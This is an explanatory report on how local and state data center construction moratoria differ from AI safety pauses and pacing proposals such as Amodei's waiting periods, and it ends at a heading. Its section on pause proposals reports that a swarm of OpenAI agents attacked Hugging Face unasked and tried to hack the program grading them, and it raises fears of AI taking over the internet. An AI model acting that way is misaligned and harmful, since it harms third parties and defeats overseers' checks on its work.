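# Data center slowdowns and AI safety pauses: how they differ and how calls for them are read and used

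## What exactly is slowed when someone calls for an AI slowdown?

An AI slowdown is a drop in how fast companies build the infrastructure for artificial intelligence or improve the models that run on it. The phrase covers proposals that have little in common. Some would stop or delay the construction of data centers, the buildings that house the computers. Others would let construction continue but hold back more capable models until their developers can make them safe. Politicians, journalists and campaigners call both "pausing AI". Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how companies build data centers and use them to develop better models.

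### From land and power to a more capable model

A data center holds servers, storage devices and network equipment. The industry calls a site "hyperscale" if it has at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, though some cover a million square feet or more, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026). Developers of these sites need land, permits and electricity. Most buy their power from the local utility, while others contract with a particular power plant or use generators on or beside the site. Roughly half of the electricity runs the computing equipment, and cooling typically uses another 40 percent.

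The next ingredient is chips. A data center that stores a company's records runs mainly on general-purpose processors, but AI work needs graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar accelerators, and high-bandwidth memory to feed them data quickly. An AI data center may need tens of thousands of these accelerators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing*.

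Powered chips supply compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. The research organization Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, multiples of one widely used Nvidia chip. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity for the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is a little over one kilowatt each, so a 100-megawatt site with the same mix of chips would hold roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents.

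Developers use compute for training and inference. Training builds a model, and pretraining is its first and largest stage. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) describes training as a one-time computation that occupies tens of thousands of accelerators for weeks to months and produces a fixed file of numbers, the model's weights. Inference recurs with every query.

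This two-part picture leaves out most of the research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models made up 9.6 percent of its spending on research and development compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. They put the share at 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest of the spending went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. Three companies are a small sample, and experiments keep chips less busy than a final run does, so the share would probably be higher if measured in calculations instead of dollars. Still, a developer that only cancels one big run keeps most of its research going.

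The link from training to capability is the weakest in the chain. OpenAI has historically used about 100 times more training compute for each numbered generation of its GPT models, but GPT-5 broke the pattern, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains. More compute usually helps, but it is not the only source of improvement. If the buildout levels off, companies could still research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

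Proposals act at different points along this chain:

- A refusal of building permits acts on land, before there is any compute at all.
- Controls on making or selling chips act one step later. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains their appeal: chips are physical and countable and come from a few suppliers, so a government can deny access to them far more easily than to data or algorithms.
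- A compute cap, a legal limit on the compute that one training run or one developer may use, acts where compute turns into research and training.
- A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which extra safety requirements, or a stop, apply. It acts on the model itself.
- A waiting period leaves the new model in existence but bars its developer, for a time, from using it to build the next one.

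The last step that can be slowed is the public release of a finished model. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count holding back a release as slowing AI development, because capabilities inside the laboratory keep growing.

### Why a data center is not tied to one use

The same data center can train AI models and answer users' queries, so a building permit does not determine which of these its chips will do. Companies commonly answer queries on the same classes of accelerator that they bought for training, a practice that *Separating Intelligence from Inference* criticizes for the money and energy it uses. Engineers who study AI's electricity demand assume mixed use. *Unlocking Heterogeneous Accelerator Flexibility in AI Data Centers* (2026) models one operator that distributes training jobs, offline batch work and live queries across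 a set of sites, hour by hour. In *Flexible Training Workloads in Large-Scale AI Data Centers for Transient-Stability Support* (2026), inference is a center's main service and training jobs use the spare power.

Those models describe what operators could do, and accounts of actual companies look similar. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after research took the larger part the year before. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents computers to outside customers and runs Google's Gemini models for paying companies. The other half serves its DeepMind laboratory and internal uses such as recommender systems, which pick what a user sees next. At Meta, outside estimates for mid-2025 put recommender systems at about half of compute and frontier AI, meaning models at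 or near the highest level of general capability reached so far, at the other half. In 2026 the developer xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center to a competitor, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a change of user that required no new construction.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A halt to new data centers would therefore affect many activities besides frontier training. Developers could also still move training into existing data centers.

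This freedom has limits. A hall full of general-purpose processors cannot be used to train a frontier model until someone replaces the equipment. Training also needs very fast connections between accelerators, while much inference does not. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) predicts that inference requiring quick responses will be located near users, in a pattern quite unlike a large training campus. Contracts can also restrict how chips are used. When a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers, the developer may have no power to move those chips to research, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains.

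One group of researchers would deliberately build such a limit into the hardware. In *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an interview in the science magazine Nautilus, two of them describe "inference-only" chips, which could run existing models efficiently but would be impractical for training new ones. Factories would stop making chips that can train models. Under this plan, a data center full of new chips could open on schedule during a pause on frontier training.

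### Moratorium, pause and pacing

"Infrastructure slowdown" is the broad term for slower growth in the data centers, chips or power available to AI, whether policy or shortage causes it. A construction moratorium is one legal way to cause such a slowdown. It halts the approval or construction of new data centers, usually for a fixed time.

The moratorium is an old tool of land-use law. The New York Department of State's *Land Use Moratoria* (2024) describes it as a local law that temporarily suspends a landowner's right to obtain development approval while the community considers changes to its plan or its rules. It quotes a court's explanation that without a halt, word of coming restrictions would often set off a race between property owners. This reasoning applies equally to a warehouse and a data center, whatever the data center's computers are used for.

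A safety pause is a halt to training, using or releasing more capable models until stated safety conditions hold. The event or finding that ends a pause or moratorium is called its exit condition. Developers could stop building more powerful systems and leave today's chatbots as they are, writes Rodriguez (2026) in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, though many people who hear "slow down AI" imagine someone switching off ChatGPT. Data center construction can also expand during a pause. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, a column on one proposed research pause, argues that today's AI needs more data centers to deliver its full benefits.

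Pacing means slowing the growth of model capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, popularized the term. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and said in the same passage that developers must slow down, so reports that he wants a pause misstate his position.

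Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, draw the boundaries differently. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they take pacing to mean slowing progress toward full automation of AI research, the point at which AI systems could improve AI systems with no human involvement. They and their colleagues later described a version in which companies that cross a risk threshold move resources from the most dangerous research to safer work. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues cite broad bans on new data centers as an example of the badly reasoned policy that a political backlash could produce and that good pacing policy should help to avoid.

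Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to go further than Amodei. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to seek an international agreement. He also prefers capping research compute to blocking models at capability thresholds. Part of this dispute is about degree, since a laboratory that pauses one large run for six weeks while continuing its other research is only pacing its progress.

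### Slowdowns that nobody proposed

Infrastructure can also grow slowly even when everyone wants it to grow faster, and power is the clearest example. Lawson and colleagues report that some utilities cannot accept new data centers until new power plants and lines are built, which typically takes several years longer than building the data centers. They cite an investment bank's finding of May 2026 that only about 50 to 60 percent of the capacity due in the next one to two years would open on time. Shortages don't explain the whole gap, because the figure includes cancellations. Lawson and colleagues also cite an analysis that found a tendency to overestimate how many data centers developers will build, so some of the missing buildings may never have been likely.

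Memory chips and money can also run short. Demand for high-bandwidth memory has grown rapidly since late 2022, and a site that has land and power will still be delayed if the memory for its servers arrives late. Epoch AI expected annual spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion in 2026. That spending already consumes most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies leading the buildout, and it may not keep growing.

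People propose a slowdown for a purpose, and they usually say when it should end. A chip shortage is unplanned and ends when supply catches up or demand falls, whether or not anyone has made a model safer in the meantime. It also does not target the most capable models. Scarce chips tend to go to the buyers who can pay, and Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause of the tight supply that raised the hourly price of GPUs by about 30 percent in 2026. A shortage may therefore limit smaller users first, whereas a safety pause would restrict the leading developers and could leave everyone else alone.

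Some data center slowdowns resemble safety pauses. A utility that makes a data center wait for a new power line is making a deliberate decision, but it does so to keep the grid reliable on the hottest and coldest days of the year. Data centers can also pause computing tasks for a few hours at such times to relieve the grid. Training is better suited to this than inference because no user is waiting for an immediate answer. The training run stops, as it would in a safety pause, but for a reason unrelated to the model's capabilities.

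### Five questions for any call to slow AI

Because the word "pause" is so vague, it helps to ask the same five questions of every proposal: what stops, why, who decides, how long the halt lasts or what ends it, and what may continue. The table applies these questions to an invented county that stops issuing building permits for data centers and an invented laboratory that postpones a training run.

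| Question | The county | The laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| What stops? | New building permits for data centers within the county | The pretraining run for one more capable model |
| Why? | Residents fear higher electricity bills, noise and heavy water use | The previous model misbehaved in tests, and engineers cannot yet explain it |
| Who decides? | The county legislature | The company's management |
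| How long, or what ends it? | Twelve months, or less if the county adopts new zoning rules sooner | No fixed date; outside evaluators must first confirm a fix |
| What may continue? | All work in existing data centers, frontier training included, and construction in the next county | Smaller experiments, service to existing users, and construction of data centers |

Even after the county passes its law against new data centers, a developer could start the largest training run in history in an existing building. The laboratory's decision to pause training does not stop construction. In the meantime, the laboratory can use the chips it had set aside for the run to serve customers, and any new chips that arrive add to the stock it can use when training resumes. Researchers call this stock compute overhang.

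Changing one answer at a time shows how much each matters. Suppose the county legislators had acted out of fear of superhuman AI. They would then share a motive with many people who want a safety pause, but their law would still stop only building permits and expire after twelve months, whatever anyone had learned about the safety of AI. Or suppose the laboratory had postponed its run because a shipment of memory chips was late. The run would start once the chips were ready, with the previous model's misbehavior still unexplained, and an outsider who knew only the new start date could not tell this delay from a safety pause.

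## Why are governments halting data center construction, and what do the halts cover?

Hundreds of American towns, cities and counties have halted data center construction, and several governors joined them during 2026. They mostly cite local concerns about electricity bills, strained grids, water, noise and land use. The halts vary widely in what they stop and how long they last. So far they have delayed only a small part of companies' planned construction.

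### Who can impose a halt

Local governments impose most moratoria because they control zoning and building permits. Most of these halts last six to twelve months, according to *Moratorium Nation*, an online inventory by mjbommar. The inventory begins with a few pauses on cryptocurrency mining in Washington State in 2018.

Local governments have turned to moratoria because courts would almost certainly reject an absolute ban as an illegal exclusion of a lawful land use, according to Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026). Some have still passed bans. Groton, Connecticut, first passed a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those larger than 12,500, according to AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. The ban still allows smaller data centers, which may make it easier to defend.

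State law determines whether a town may impose even a temporary halt. Some states expressly authorize local moratoria. In others, a town has to rely on its police power, the general authority to protect public health and welfare, and state courts disagree about how much that power allows. A developer can also challenge a moratorium on procedural grounds, for instance because the council gave too little notice or passed a resolution where the law required an ordinance. Few courts have ruled on these questions in data center cases.

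Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, voted down a proposed moratorium after a state senator wrote that the county had no authority to impose one and threatened legal action, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* reports that developers have sued in other places and that several governments rescinded or replaced their moratoria in response.

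Bodies without zoning power can stop a data center too. Legal 500 describes a municipal utility authority that refused water and sewer service to data centers at the request of the towns that govern it. In Ohio, a halt on new data center connections to the grid run by the utility AEP Ohio lasted until July 2025. Governors act through state agencies, which issue the environmental permits that many large projects need.

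Moratoria rarely affect projects that already have their approvals. State law often gives developers a vested right to finish what they lawfully began under the old rules. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, such rights are likely to protect many pending projects from new local limits. The halts therefore mainly affect projects in early planning.

### New York's order and the bill beside it

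New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centers on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The order directs the Department of Environmental Conservation to set aside applications for discretionary permits, which require officials to exercise judgment, for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. It does not forbid construction, and a project that needs only local approvals may proceed. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.* explains that a project that needs only routine state permits, such as registrations, may also proceed.

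New York's data center moratorium has no fixed deadline, as Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out. It lasts until the Department of Public Service completes an environmental impact statement for the whole industry, so a late study would prolong it. News reports, including Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026), gave the length as up to one year, which is Hochul's estimate.

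New York's study must cover energy demand, water use and quality, air quality, noise, and any disproportionate effects on disadvantaged communities, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Meanwhile, a group of officials is examining grid connections and who should pay for them. The environmental department has twelve months to report on whether its rules for large water users are adequate. The state's development agency also had to write guidance for towns that negotiate with developers over local hiring, infrastructure and community funds.

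New York's legislature had already passed a stricter measure, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on June 4. The votes were 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

| | Hochul's order | The legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size at which the halt applies | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
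| Length | Until the state finishes its environmental study | One year |
| Projects spared | Those whose state permit applications were complete before July 14 | Those that began construction on or before the day the law takes effect |
| Uses exempt | Manufacturing, research, education, medical care | The same |
| Other provisions | Studies, guidance and a possible fund for the grid | New electricity and water rates, renewable-energy and labor duties, public hearings |
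| Position in early December 2026 | In force | Awaiting the governor's decision |

In May, Hochul said that a full moratorium was not under discussion, but two months later she imposed one and campaigned on it (WAMC, *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*, 2026). She has until the end of the year to sign or veto the bill, which technology companies strongly oppose (WXXI News, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). Hodgson Russ predicted a veto. On December 2, the bill was on its way to her desk and its supporters were pressing her to sign it (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026).

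### Maine, Texas and the West Coast

Maine nearly became the first state to bar permits for large data centers. Its legislature voted to do so until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April. According to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), she objected that it did not exempt one project that had strong community support.

Texas matters far more to the industry. Developers plan 241 more data centers there with a combined capacity of about 98,600 megawatts, roughly ten times what they plan in New York, according to figures from the tracking company Cleanview cited in *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026). In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on grid connections for data centers and an audit of projects. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes one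 early effect, a resolution against data center development that the council of the small city of Jefferson passed unanimously on August 10.

Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator not to issue permits for data center projects. The law firm Bracewell thinks the order covers every project, including those not waiting for a grid connection, and expects it to last until the grid operator finishes its review in mid-December, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. If the order does cover every project, a developer probably cannot avoid the halt by generating its own power, since large generators usually need environmental permits too.

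The November election could extend the Texas halt or replace it. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, wants construction to stop until the state passes laws that protect residents, as The Insider's *После выборов регулирование дата-центров в США стало политикой штатов* reports. During the campaign she promised to ban approvals of new projects. She said she did not hate data centers, only the way they take advantage of Texas.

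Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, after a ban on projects that involve state land. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls the result a de facto moratorium. In New York, Texas and Oregon, the halt came from the governor rather than a new law, so a governor could probably also end it without new legislation.

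In California, cities were the first to halt data center approvals. Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven measures in September, mainly on disclosure, environmental studies and grid protection. Within weeks, Oakland's council unanimously approved a 45-day moratorium on new approvals, and San Francisco approved a similar one, according to La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers*. Without an extension, Oakland's halt would have expired by the end of November.

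Other local halts differ widely in their terms. Oregon City's lasts 120 days, applies in five industrial and mixed-use zones, and also covers energy storage; the city had no data center applications at the time. Montgomery County, Maryland, chose an 18-month halt with a 25-megawatt threshold, according to S&P Global. The council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 on November 9 to keep its moratorium until June 30, 2027 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Independence County, Arkansas, has halted data centers through 2031 because of its limited water supply, although nobody had proposed one there.

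### How many moratoria there are

Counts of local moratoria from the summer of 2026 range from 54 to more than 530, largely because they include different things. The Bipartisan Policy Center had the lowest count, 54, for July. The National League of Cities found at least 76 local governments that had adopted or tried to adopt a moratorium or ban, most of them successfully. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) adds that the true number is probably higher. Brookings reported 100 or more localities with approved moratoria.

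Counts are larger when they include more than moratoria. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, includes permanent bans in a total since 2023 and says that local governments enacted the vast majority in 2026. The news site Heatmap, cited in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*, counted over 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centers, a description that also covers restrictions other than moratoria. "A few hundred" is a fair answer for moratoria alone, but a more exact number depends on the definition.

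Good Jobs First, a watchdog group that studies business subsidies, found in March that lawmakers in at least 11 states had introduced bills that session to temporarily ban data center construction. By late July, at least 15 states had considered such a ban, according to Brookings. Most such bills do not become law. A South Dakota committee shelved one in February, for example, and Michigan's governor opposes any attempt to block data centers.

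Voters have been more willing than legislators to restrict data centers. On November 3, they decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers in ten states and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review. Many of these measures capped power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, rather than banning all data centers.

### How many projects they delay

The most quoted figures on disrupted projects come from Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks local opposition. Its *Q1 2026* lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. The firm's total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. The quarterly total fell to $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The number of opposition groups more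 than doubled, from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, according to Fortune (2026).

These dollar figures combine the value of blocked and delayed projects rather than measuring the cost of the disruption, so a $5 billion campus whose hearing slips by four months would presumably add the full $5 billion. Fortune and TechRadar both wrote "cancelled" where Data Center Watch has "blocked", but a developer that fails in one place can try again or go elsewhere. AI Now describes a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line to Mississippi, close enough to affect the same residents' air and water.

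Opposition is only one cause of delay. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated in February that 30 to 50 percent of the 140 projects due in 2026 would open late or not at all. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints and equipment shortages among the causes.

The research firm SemiAnalysis tried to isolate the effect of moratoria by having analysts and AI agents compare each active restriction with the records of thousands of projects. By September the firm was tracking more than 400 local measures in 17 states. The local moratoria in force covered areas with about 20 gigawatts of planned capacity but were likely to delay only about 1.5 gigawatts of it. New York's order was likely to delay another 0.8 gigawatts, bringing the total to three projects and 2.3 gigawatts, compared with the 38 gigawatts that the firm expects to come online in 2027.

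Moratoria have delayed few projects because, legally, a moratorium holds up a project only if it covers the site and is in force when the developer needs an approval. Many end before then, and some projects are waiting for equipment or a lawsuit anyway. Michigan has 45 moratoria, but they cover almost no planned capacity. A Pennsylvania township did delay a project by adopting its moratorium before the developer, NorthPoint, had filed for a special exception. Local approval has slipped to 2027, and NorthPoint is still pursuing the project.

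SemiAnalysis left out the Texas halt on environmental permits, which could outweigh everything it counted. Its method also misses projects that developers never proposed because an area looked hostile. Archie Hall of *The Economist*, who reported from Michigan and Ohio, thinks this deterrence is the larger risk to the industry, though he guesses that it affects where companies build data centers more than whether they build them. Even with those gaps, the audit is better evidence about moratoria than the Data Center Watch totals, which cover every form of local opposition, not just legal halts.

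### The reasons officials give

The main reason given in New York's order is that ordinary New Yorkers should not pay for the grid upgrades that large users require. The order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests waiting for grid connections in May 2026, more than 8 gigawatts of them made during 2025. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium* (2026) reports that Hochul also cited concerns about water and other natural resources when she announced the order, and said she would try to repeal the sales tax exemption for large data centers.

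Local governments give similar reasons. Memphis's draft ordinance lists high electricity demand, backup generators, substations, battery storage, cooling equipment and water. Edmond wants time to consider land use. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* reports that the town supervisor of Perth, New York, cited energy use and a wish to keep local control.

None of these officials gave AI safety as a reason for the halt. The federal moratorium bill is an exception among construction halts, since it would last until Congress passes AI legislation.

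New York's definition of a data center also suggests that the state's halt isn't motivated by concern about dangerous AI models. The order covers any building that houses servers, computing or telecommunications equipment and uses enough electricity, whatever the equipment is for. It therefore covers a 60-megawatt site that stores business records but not a 49-megawatt site full of AI chips, which could hold about 44,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's ratio for late 2025. The order also exempts the AI supercomputer run by Empire AI, the state's own research consortium.

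Hochul handles AI safety separately from data center construction. She is setting up a research center at Binghamton University where 80 researchers will test AI systems for safety and security (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*). The two policies still get mixed up. *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026), a report in a real-estate newspaper, describes new transparency, safety and incident-reporting requirements as rules for data center developers and operators. These requirements appear to belong to the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, which applies to AI developers and does not halt construction.

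The people who demand moratoria often have broader concerns than the officials who write them. Brookings mentions fears about jobs and the power of large technology companies, and suggests that data centers have become the physical symbol of both. A resident may well support a zoning moratorium because she distrusts AI, but the law will still require a study of noise and water.

### The case for a pause, and what it leaves undone

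There are good reasons for the moratoria as ordinary local regulation. In May 2026, more than 350 residents came to a town board meeting in Lysander, near Syracuse, to oppose a proposed 300-megawatt data center on a 120-acre campus. The board unanimously approved a six-month halt. A town that has never regulated such a building needs time to decide how loud it may be, how much water it may use and how far it must be from houses. If the town approves the project before writing these rules, vested rights may exempt the project from them.

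Data centers can also raise costs for people who had no say in them. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, the legislature's audit commission estimated that unconstrained demand for power would double within ten years, mainly because of data centers, and that meeting even half of that demand would be very difficult. It expected costs to rise for customers generally. AI Now argues for statewide moratoria because a resident of one county may pay for a data center in the next. New York Assembly member Kelles argues in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response* that a state should know the cumulative effect of these projects before it issues more permits.

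Governments often lack the facts to write good rules because figures on the energy and water use of individual data centers are frequently unavailable or inconsistent. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, calls data and transparency "the hardest part" in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* (Randolph, 2026). A data center's effects also depend on its location. For instance, a cooling system that saves water may use much more electricity, so a rule that suits southern Nevada could be a poor one for New York.

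Opponents argue that delay harms the economy. The data center operator Digital Realty told Reuters that New York's halt would probably push investment out of the state. Virginia's audit commission credits the industry with 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion of the state's annual economic output. New York has much less to lose at present. Cleanview counts nine large data centers there, totaling 205 megawatts, though developers had plans for 25 more. Another drawback is that moratoria protect companies that have already built. National Law Review notes that existing data centers face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

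Brookings accepts that communities may need time, but argues that a moratorium is no substitute for oversight. A halt may quiet residents for a while without slowing projects already under way, and it achieves little unless officials use the time to collect data, consult residents and agree on rules. Brookings prefers reporting requirements, audits and enforceable protection for people's electricity bills, which a government can adopt with or without a halt.

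This objection is stronger against some moratoria than others. New York's order assigns studies to named agencies, with deadlines for several of them. A 45-day halt leaves very little time for such work. AI Now, which supports moratoria, recommends at least 180 days so that residents have a real chance to take part. Even a long halt does not by itself require a company to disclose its water use. There is also little evidence on which rules work. The Insider reports that an independent review for Colorado Springs proposed 14 possible measures but found almost no national data on the results of different approaches.

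On December 3, President Trump signed a federal law that requires data center developers to pay for the power generation and transmission their sites need, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs law to speed up energy projects*. If the law works as intended, it will address the main concern in New York's order without halting any projects. It would not reduce noise or protect local water supplies, and it also makes energy and infrastructure projects harder to challenge in court.

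## What do calls for a safety pause ask developers to stop?

The best-known calls for a safety pause ask developers to hold back certain models or kinds of research, but not to stop building data centers. They differ greatly in how much they would stop. A 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause on larger models, and a 2025 statement asked for a ban on superintelligence. The proposals of late 2026 rely mostly on waiting periods and safety conditions. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused some of their own work.

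### From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but the laboratories did not pause. Developers and outside experts would have used the time to write shared safety rules. Work on existing models could continue, and the letter said it was not asking for a halt to AI development in general. Its only request about hardware was that regulators track large pools of computing capacity.

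Amodei still thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, because developers would have had no good use for the time. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of later ones. He believes that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. His objection to the 2023 letter does not address its call to give governments time to write rules, and he now counts time for public debate among the benefits of slowing down.

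The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, from the same institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition has no time limit and would end only after broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Developers could still build anything short of superintelligence, including new frontier models. The statement is a few lines long and does not mention chips or data centers. It also does not explain how a developer would know in advance that a training run would produce superintelligence.

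Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### Why the calls turned to AI that builds AI

In June 2026 the debate shifted from how powerful new models are to how developers build them. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic disclosed that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which was speeding up its work. It argued that with enough compute, this trend could end in recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic said this had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

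Anthropic did not stop anything in response. It planned to spend the following months talking with governments, researchers and rival companies about whether a coordinated slowdown could work in practice, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he saw no real cause for concern. He thought AI writing more of Anthropic's code suggested that the technology is helpful, and that progress might or might not speed up.

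That same month, Amodei asked the government to go further and require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. In July, staff at AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei adopted the phrase in his September 12 essay.

Amodei gave two reasons in September for slowing down now. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of models. The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack it. They also tried to hack the program grading their performance. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the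 same faults could take over much of the internet.

He proposed three steps:

- Frontier companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. This step stops nothing by itself, but the evaluators could check whether a company was keeping its promises.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
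- Democratic governments would seek similar coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within days but also rejected a halt. "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'," he wrote, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He thought companies could start without new laws or an exemption from antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors. He said OpenAI had already begun to write a safety case before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a frontier model significantly more capable. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding it for success.

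None of this told a company how much slower to go. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained about pacing: "No one knows what that means." He thought the vagueness led opponents to accuse supporters of wanting things they did not want, and supporters to promise benefits that might never come.

### Amodei's November proposals, step by step

On November 30, less than two weeks later, Amodei published five principles for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The fullest press account is Diario TI's Spanish-language article *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

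Before training starts, the company would assess the model's risks. It would examine the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches human intentions), the company's security, and the company's ability to monitor the model. It would repeat the assessment before staff began using the model. Both assessments come early because a model can do harm before its release, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The company would also have to report serious incidents.

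Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would then test the model. They would look for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and national security, and for signs that humans could lose control of the model. If they found an unacceptable risk, a regulator could block its release, internal use or training.

Throughout this process, independent evaluators would work inside the company with access like that of employees. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee.

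Once the company had trained a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt. According to Diario TI, human engineers could also keep working on the next models with help from older ones, so the wait would slow AI's contribution to AI research rather than the research as a whole.

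That contribution may be large. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was a major reason, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

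The fifth principle is the closest to a ban. If a model passed certain capability thresholds and the company had not improved safety and security to match, the government could block its training or deployment. A qualified agency would set the thresholds. Amodei did not propose specific thresholds, so nobody can yet tell whether the law would have stopped any existing model.

How strict the scheme would be depends on details that do not yet exist. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, supports the risk assessments but worries that companies could write them to satisfy the law without becoming safer. He also points out that the major laboratories already test their models before release, so requiring tests would change little unless a bad result had consequences. He writes that companies have given evaluators some access, but not to everything an employee can see, partly to protect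 trade secrets.

### Capability thresholds or compute caps

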